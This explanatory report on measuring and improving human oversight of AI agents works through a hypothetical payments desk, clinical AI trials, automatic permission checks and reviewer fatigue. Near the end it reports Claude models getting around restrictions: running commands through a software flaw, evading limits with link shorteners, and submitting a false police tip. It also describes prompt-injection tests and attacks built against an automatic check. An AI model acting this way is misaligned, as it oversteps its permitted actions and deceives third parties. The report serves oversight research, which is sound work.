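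| One new kind of action each month | A second check on a random tenth of approvals, about 120 hours a month at full volume | The catch rate and the time per action hold steady | The estimated number of harmful approvals exceeds 1.8 a day |

If reviewers catch between 13 and 16 of the 24 harmful actions, the desk should extend the second stage. A desk with a true catch rate of 70% would catch 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time.

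### Randomised comparisons

A randomised comparison assigns the AI to cases, days, people or sites at random. Apart from luck, the groups then differ only in whether they have the AI, so the trial can show whether people do better with it than without it. Randomising individual cases quickly gives large, similar groups, but the same reviewers handle cases with and without the AI and may carry habits from one to the other. Randomising people avoids most of this problem but needs many more people than the desk's five.

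The desk would also struggle to count its errors. It would need about 290 harmful actions per group to tell a 70% catch rate from an 80% one, and collecting them would take 97 working days. Finding every miss in that time would require about 5,800 hours of careful checking. Hospitals can find misses more easily because patients whose illness a reviewer missed often come back.

### The MASAI trial

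MASAI, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with standard double reading in ordinary Swedish screening. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes its design. Women at four sites in southwest Sweden took part unless they opted out, which 0.2% did in the first part of the trial. Once a woman's images were ready, software randomly assigned them to one of the two methods.

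In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the other group, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined who read it and what they saw:

- One radiologist read examinations with a score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
- For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists first read the images without the marks.
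- The software flagged the riskiest 1%, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false.

Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read. Radiologists saw the risk score for every examination in the AI group. The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists through the prevalence effect. They expected that people who knew how common cancer was among examinations with similar scores would raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones.

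The main danger was that one radiologist would miss cancers that two would have found. The researchers planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women and could have halted the trial if the detection rate with AI had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the standard group. They also watched the recall rate throughout, since a drop could be an early sign of missed cancers.

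The scores sorted the examinations well. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, the 7% with a score of 10 had 208 of the 244 cancers that the radiologists found. The 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 accounted for only six of these cancers.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, report the cancers detected and the workload for all the women in the trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, add the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. These include the cancers that the radiologists missed.

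| | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using the AI did 44% fewer readings and caught a larger share of cancers, with no more false alarms. The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI. The measured ratio of interval cancers with AI to those without it was 0.88, with a range from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI method therefore stayed within the limit, but the trial does not show that it reduces interval cancers.

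Some of the additional cancers may also have been harmless. With AI, radiologists found 68 cancers that had not spread beyond where they started, compared with 45 without it. Some cancers of this kind never cause illness, but about half of the increase was in the high-grade form, which is more dangerous.

The trial tested the AI, the reading rules and the radiologists together, so it cannot show how well the radiologists would have caught the AI's errors under other rules. All 16 radiologists worked at one unit, and most were experienced. Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on the AI could grow over time.

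### An AI aid that helped less in service

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, uses AI Consult, a tool in which a language model reads a clinician's notes during a visit, gives advice, and shows a red alert if the recorded diagnosis or treatment looks wrong or harmful. The clinician still has to judge whether the AI is right. An early study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

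Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested a nearly identical tool in 2025 in a randomised trial that assigned 52 clinicians to work with it and 51 without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but that difference could be due to chance.

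The tool may still have helped a little, since the plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Experts also gave higher ratings to the notes and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool, which agrees with the early study. The two studies mainly differ in what they measured. Many patients recover after a poor decision, and some get worse after a good one, so fewer errors may not visibly change patients' health within two weeks. Detecting an effect on rarer outcomes such as death would take a trial of more than 100,000 patients.

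Clinicians' reactions also limited the benefit. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the AI's advice as safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts judged their response unjustified in 716. A silent trial would have measured how often the advice was safe and appropriate, but not how clinicians responded to it.

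In Sweden, the risk score decided how many radiologists read an examination, so nobody could ignore it altogether. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians were free to disregard the advice, and the researchers did nothing extra to encourage its use. In the early study, researchers had actively encouraged clinicians to use the advice, and the results depended on that encouragement.

### Finding the cases that reviewers let through

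All of these trials depend on learning the truth about cases that reviewers passed. Follow-up is the cheapest way to do this, but it can overcount or undercount the errors reviewers missed. It overcounts when it includes errors that no reviewer could have caught. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. Even in hindsight, 69% showed no sign of cancer.

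Follow-up also misses errors that only become apparent later. In MASAI, the AI group had about 420 known cancers after two years and the standard group about 355. Because the women were randomly assigned, the groups probably had similar numbers of cancers, so some in the standard group may have remained undetected. If that group had as many cancers as the AI group, its radiologists caught about 63% of them, not 73.8%. Chance could explain part of the difference in known cancers.

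Organisations sometimes check only the cases that somebody has already questioned. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied 93,326 chest X-rays in England. Experts rechecked most of those on which the AI and the human report disagreed. Of the 558 people later diagnosed with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the human reader had called normal and the AI had called abnormal. Another 33 had an X-ray that both had called normal. Rechecking only the disagreements could not have found those 33, whose diagnosis took a median of 177 days, compared with 38 when both had reported something abnormal.

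Over 20 working days, the desk's reviewers stop 84 of 120 harmful actions and approve the other 36, out of 23,438 approvals in total. Re-examining only the stopped actions would reveal none of these 36 misses. Suppose that complaints reveal 15 of them, and that a second reviewer examines a random sample of 2,400 approvals and finds 4 harmful ones. Each sampled approval represents about 9.8 approvals, so the estimated number of misses is 39.

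| Method | Misses counted | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Re-examining only stopped actions | 0 | 100% |
| Adding complaints | 15 | 85% |
| Adding a random second review instead | About 39 | 68% |

The random review comes closest to the true rate of 70%, but it found only 4 harmful actions, so the plausible range runs from about 46% to 89%. Three months of the same review would take 360 hours. If it found 12 harmful actions, the range would narrow to 55% to 81%. Planted cases give a more precise figure for less work, but the random review covers errors that the agents actually made, including kinds that nobody thought to plant.

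The second reviewer should not know what the first one decided, so the desk should mix some stopped actions into the sample. Second reviewers also miss harmful actions. If they catch only 80% of those in the sample, the estimated number missed by the first reviewers rises from 39 to 49, and the first reviewers' catch rate falls to 63%. The desk can measure the second reviewers' catch rate by adding a few known harmful actions to the sample.

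When the two reviewers disagree, a third person should settle the case, because the first reviewer may have been right. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which an AI and hospital staff extracted the same information from medical records. In nearly half of the discrepancies, the staff had made the error.

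## Changing the review when people miss too much

Suppose the invented desk plants 504 harmful actions over 21 working days, and its five reviewers stop 302 of them, or 60%. The margin of error is about 4 points, so bad luck cannot explain why they fall short of the 70% the company needs. About 2.4 harmful actions a day take effect, more than the 1.8 the company tolerates.

Before changing the review, the desk should find out why reviewers miss harmful actions, because longer breaks won't help reviewers who lack information. An auditor could mix 50 of the missed actions with acceptable ones and give them to reviewers who have not seen them, allowing half the reviewers the usual 1.5 minutes per action and the other half 3 minutes. The 1.5-minute group shows how many missed actions are caught by luck on a second review. If the 3-minute group catches far more, reviewers were short of time. If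 both groups miss most of them but recognise the harm once they see the supplier's full history, the review screen is leaving out information they need.

### Sending reviewers fewer cases

A careful review takes 3 minutes, so the desk's reviewers would have enough time if only half the actions reached them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical checkpoints for the same coding agent, one that sends a person 5 actions a day and one that sends 500. The second involves more oversight but has the worse outcome, because each request uses up attention and makes the person more likely to approve automatically. This result comes from modelling, not from a study of people, so the desk can't use it to estimate how much it would gain from sending reviewers fewer actions.

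The gain depends on which actions the reviewers no longer see. The overall catch rate is the share of harmful actions that reach reviewers multiplied by the catch rate on those. Suppose halving the volume raises reviewers' catch rate from 60% to 80%. If they still see 90% of the harmful actions, the overall rate is 72%. If they see only 75%, it is 60%, the same as before the change.

Wei You Pan, an executive at MongoDB, suggests in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks choose which cases people review based on customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. A person would review a large transfer to a new counterparty but not the assembly of documents. Pan also cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. Companies therefore have a financial reason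 to exempt too many actions from review. Fraudsters can also evade fixed limits, for example by sending invoices for £950 once they learn that payments under £1,000 skip review. The desk should send reviewers a random sample of the exempt actions.

Coding agents can act without asking permission if they work in a sandbox, a restricted area where they can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that this cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The protection depends on configuring the sandbox correctly, and Anthropic calls the approach "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs its own settings.

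### Showing consequences instead of commands

More time does not help a reviewer who cannot tell what an action will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw a request's consequences approved less than half as many unsafe requests as people who saw a short description. The display followed four principles: restate what the user asked for, tie the approval to the exact action, combine the action's effect with those of earlier steps, and let the reviewer check each claim. At the desk, "update supplier record 4417" could become "future payments will go to an account first added yesterday". Ordinary software should take that fact from the records, because the agent may describe its action incorrectly.

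Half the requests in the study were unsafe, so the gain might be smaller where harm is rare. The display also took longer to read, and people refused more safe requests. If the desk's rate of wrong stops rose in the same proportion, from 2% to 3.4%, reviewers would wrongly stop about 17 more requests a day. At ten minutes to write up each one, that would add nearly 3 hours of work a day.

### Judging first, resting and rotating

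A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer cannot be swayed by it in that first decision. To check a change to a supplier's bank details, the reviewer could read the supplier's message and record, type in the account that should receive the money, and only then see the agent's proposal. Software would flag any mismatch.

Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment in which measures of this kind, called cognitive forcing functions, reduced overreliance on AI. Radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial also read the images before the software's marks appeared, but the trial did not test that rule separately. People may dislike systems that make them work harder, and the extra work takes time. An extra minute on every action would take 20 of the desk's 30 hours, while an extra minute on only the 60 riskiest actions a day would take one hour. Judging first also does not protect against a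 forged message that deceives both the agent and the reviewer.

The evidence on rest breaks comes from other jobs and is mixed. Breaks greatly reduced misses among factory inspectors who worked at a machine's pace, but made no difference to airport screeners who set their own pace. Giving each reviewer five minutes off in every half-hour would take one of their six hours and cut the time per action from 1.5 minutes to 1.25. The breaks could therefore lower the catch rate unless there were fewer cases or more staff. They are worth trying if misses cluster late in the shift or in the busy hour.

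Rotation moves reviewers to other work, including preparing payments without the agents. Preparing payments would maintain the skills they need to judge the agents' work, but it would leave them less time for the review queue.

### Adding a second reader

If one reviewer misses 40% of harmful actions and a second independently misses 40%, only 16% get past both. In practice, two people with the same screen and training tend to miss the same actions. The table shows four possible outcomes when each reviewer alone catches 60%.

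| How the misses overlap | Caught by at least one of two | Harmful actions approved per day |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 84% | 1.0 |
| Half the actions are easy (85% caught), half hard (35%) | 78% | 1.3 |
| 60% are easy (95% caught), and 40% look innocent on the screen (7.5%) | 66% | 2.1 |
| Identical | 60% | 2.4 |

In the third row, the desk would double its reading and still fall short of 70%. Even a person and a machine can miss many of the same cases. In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, testers refused only 5% of the commands that the automatic check had missed.

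The desk can measure the overlap before it hires anyone by having two reviewers separately judge the same 100 planted cases. If each misses about 40 and they have about 16 of those misses in common, a second reader is worth having. If they have 34 in common, as in the third row, the money would be better spent on the screen.

A second reader helps more if they do not know the first reader's decision and have different evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier. Adding a second reader also causes more wrong stops, because either reader can stop an action. If each reader wrongly stops 2% of good actions, the desk could go from 24 wrong stops a day to about 47. If the same five people did both readings, they would have 45 seconds for each, so the desk should keep second readings for its riskiest actions.

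### Letting an automatic check handle routine cases

An automatic check blocks actions that look harmful and lets the rest go ahead. In Anthropic's study, its check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers. Anthropic says the check's rate stayed the same regardless of session length. The check also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a separate sample.

If a check did as well on payments, it would block about 5 harmful and 5 acceptable actions a day. Reviewers could examine those ten thoroughly, and the prevalence effect would no longer cause misses because half of the ten would be harmful. The remaining 1,190 or so actions would include about 0.7 harmful ones a day, or one in 1,800. Reviewers would probably miss most of those if the desk asked them to read everything the check let through.

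As a side effect, the whole desk depends on the check's accuracy. Anthropic measured that accuracy on clearly dangerous commands, and the desk's harmful payments may be harder to recognise. The desk would need to run the check on its own past cases first, then keep planting cases and sampling what the check allows. It also needs a rule for what to do when the check isn't working well. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

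### Making a miss cost less

The remaining remedy reduces harm without raising the reviewers' catch rate. If the desk held each approved payment for 24 hours, and staff found half of the harmful ones in that time by comparing payments with suppliers' statements, the number taking effect would fall from 2.4 a day to 1.2, which is within the company's limit.

Salerno and colleagues found that developers deciding on an agent's request already consider whether they can undo the action and work out afterwards what happened. Software can also protect work from being lost. For example, Claude Code now checks for unsaved changes before running a command that could discard them.

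Holding payments makes urgent ones late, and no delay can recover a customer's data once an agent has emailed it to a stranger. Reviewers may also take less care when they know that someone can reverse a mistake. Most of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. The desk should therefore measure the catch rate again after introducing the delay, and practise reversing a payment before relying on that safeguard.

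### The argument that oversight wears people down

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that remedies like these need to be part of an agent's design from the start. They claim that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

The argument has three steps. Someone who uses an agent also has to supervise it, which means following a long plan, judging each step as an expert would and foreseeing its consequences, all from information that arrives faster than anyone can read it. People then fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan. Over months, they practise the underlying work less and lose the skill to notice when something is wrong.

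The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results. A tired reviewer approves whatever sounds fluent, so training could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer's job harder. An agent might also learn which failures people tend to overlook. The paper infers this risk from known effects, not from measurements of working agents.

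Their proposals fall into six groups:

- Friction at important moments, such as recording a view before seeing the agent's, or a prompt asking what evidence would change the reviewer's mind.
- Decisions about which actions need approval, including limits on what the agent may do alone, and review of related actions in one batch.
- Monitoring of reviewers' behaviour, including planted errors that trigger a break or retraining when someone misses them.
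- Training, with regular unaided practice.
- Breaks, rotation and shared shifts.
- Job design that keeps reviewers from profiting when the agent's work goes through, and removes output targets that discourage scrutiny.

The paper doesn't estimate how much each measure would raise a catch rate. Its evidence that skills decline includes self-reports and studies of students, and the colonoscopy studies of experienced doctors have conflicting results. The last group of measures is still easy for the desk to adopt. For example, managers can stop praising reviewers for clearing the queue, if they do so now.

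Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a plan. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because few users read them closely and a wrong explanation can mislead.

### Should people leave routine approval?

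Because reviewers get tired, Anthropic has made the automatic check the default instead of asking them. The company says the check matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. The strongest evidence is the study of dangerous commands. Outside testers also tried 72 ways of hijacking the agent through text it reads, ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the check on. With only 72 scenarios, however, the success rate for new ones could be as high as 4%. The testers had also refined the attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who worked on the current one might do better.

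The check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands run, as Willison points out, and even a rare miss could do severe damage. This is a reason to keep a person reviewing the few actions that could do great damage, as Anthropic still recommends. It doesn't justify going back to routine approval, because the testers would have let far more of the dangerous commands through.

Accountability is a separate reason to keep a human reviewer. Pan argues that a checkpoint may have to stay for audits even if people rarely intervene there. But Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they can't prevent. A reviewer who approves 240 actions a day in half the time they need is close to that position. The desk would get more real accountability from a named manager who answers for the check's error rate and can switch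 the agents off. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, because the manager watches results over many cases and changes the system.

The most serious objection is that an automatic check with a blind spot misses the same kind of action every time, for every customer, whereas different people miss at least partly different things. Yan cites a benchmark in which automatic permission systems missed some actions that went beyond the user's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built artificial attacks on Anthropic's check. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. An update can therefore introduce new failures, and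 an organisation that no longer has human reviewers may not notice them.

Mitchell and colleagues also want to use automated checks and save people's attention for decisions that need it, so the two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. For an organisation like the desk, the evidence supports taking people out of routine approval once the organisation has measured how well the automated check works on its own cases, and having them use the time saved to review severe actions, blocked actions and a random sample of the rest.

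### Signs to watch after launch

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if reviewers approve as a formality, the agent is in effect more independent than company policy allows. It recommends collecting evidence such as approval times, the shares of proposals edited and rejected, and the quality of a sample of reviews. Each of these measures can look good while the review gets worse.

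| Sign | Worrying change | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Falls, or stays flat as actions get more complex | The clock may run while the case waits unread |
| Share of actions stopped | Falls | The agents may have improved, or reviewers may step in by other means |
| Planted cases caught | Falls | A steady rate may mean that the plants are easy or recognisable |
| Queue length | Grows | A short queue may mean that reviewers are rushing |
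| Records opened per action | Falls | Reviewers may open a record without reading it |

*Habituation at the Gate* shows that decision time can be a misleading measure of how carefully people review. As 400 reviewers of agent-written code gained experience, the time before they completed a review grew 3.5-fold, but they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines and approved more changes. The study suggests that the code waited longer in a queue and that reviewers spent less time inspecting it. Approval rates for code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

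Approval rates can also be misleading. Wu and colleagues cite usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. A count of refused prompts would not include those interruptions.

The desk normally stops about 140 of 6,000 actions a week. With only chance variation, the number would fall between about 117 and 164 in 19 weeks out of 20. One week at 125 is therefore weak evidence of a problem, but two weeks below 117 are reason to look at the planted cases.

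Mitchell and colleagues note that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. A measure also becomes less useful once reviewers try to score well on it. Reviewers who know that quick approvals count against them can leave each case open for a minute while doing something else.

### Time to detection and the false police tip

None of these signs shows how long a missed error goes unnoticed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. The models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data behind a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. According to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude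 AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of these cases to persistence, its term for Claude working around a restriction when it should stop.

In one case, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions barred logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

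Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little harm because the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. If detectives had received it, they could have spent more than two months on a false lead before anyone could warn them.

The number of harmful actions in effect but undiscovered is roughly the number missed per day times the average number of days until somebody finds them. At 2.4 misses a day and two working days to discovery, the desk would have about 5 outstanding. If discovery took 50 working days, about as long as the police tip went unnoticed, it would have 120 with the same catch rate.

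The desk should record two intervals for each miss, from the action to its discovery and from the discovery to telling whoever it affects. The average time to discovery will be too short, because it leaves out misses that nobody has found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. In July, after searching about 141,000 records of its models' activity, Anthropic reported three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in a set of records the search had overlooked. An average calculated in July would have left out this case, which had already gone unnoticed for six months.

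Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, though a search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. The desk can test its own searches more thoroughly by planting false payments to a company account among the approved ones and timing how long the accounts staff take to notice.

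Anthropic also tightened its restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. When the company tested its new blocking tools, they stopped all the reported cases. The company already knew about those cases, so the result is little evidence of whether the tools would stop a new kind of unintended action.

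### When to test again

A test result describes one set of reviewers, agents and working conditions. The desk should decide in advance which changes make the result out of date and how much of the testing to repeat.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model runs the agents | It makes different mistakes, and reviewers carry over their trust in the old one | A silent trial, new planted cases from its errors, then the full test |
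| Volume doubles | Five reviewers have 45 seconds per action | The capacity calculation and a test at the new pace |
| The agents take on a new kind of action | Reviewers have never seen its errors | A second check on all actions of that kind |
| The approval screen or the automatic check changes | Reviewers see different evidence or different cases | A comparison of old and new on the same cases |
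| Two of the five reviewers leave | The average may have depended on them | The test for the newcomers, after several months |
| Reviewers catch under 66% of planted cases over 21 days | Chance alone would rarely take a 70% desk that low | The search for the cause, then a remedy |
| A serious miss goes undiscovered for over a month | The later checks have failed as well as the reviewer | A covert test of the whole process |

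After it applies a remedy, the desk should also keep measuring how much reviewers miss. If it acts after the worst month of the year, the next month will probably look better whatever it changed, because a very bad result is usually partly bad luck. To separate the effect of the new screen from luck, the desk could give the screen to some reviewers first and swap the groups after a month.
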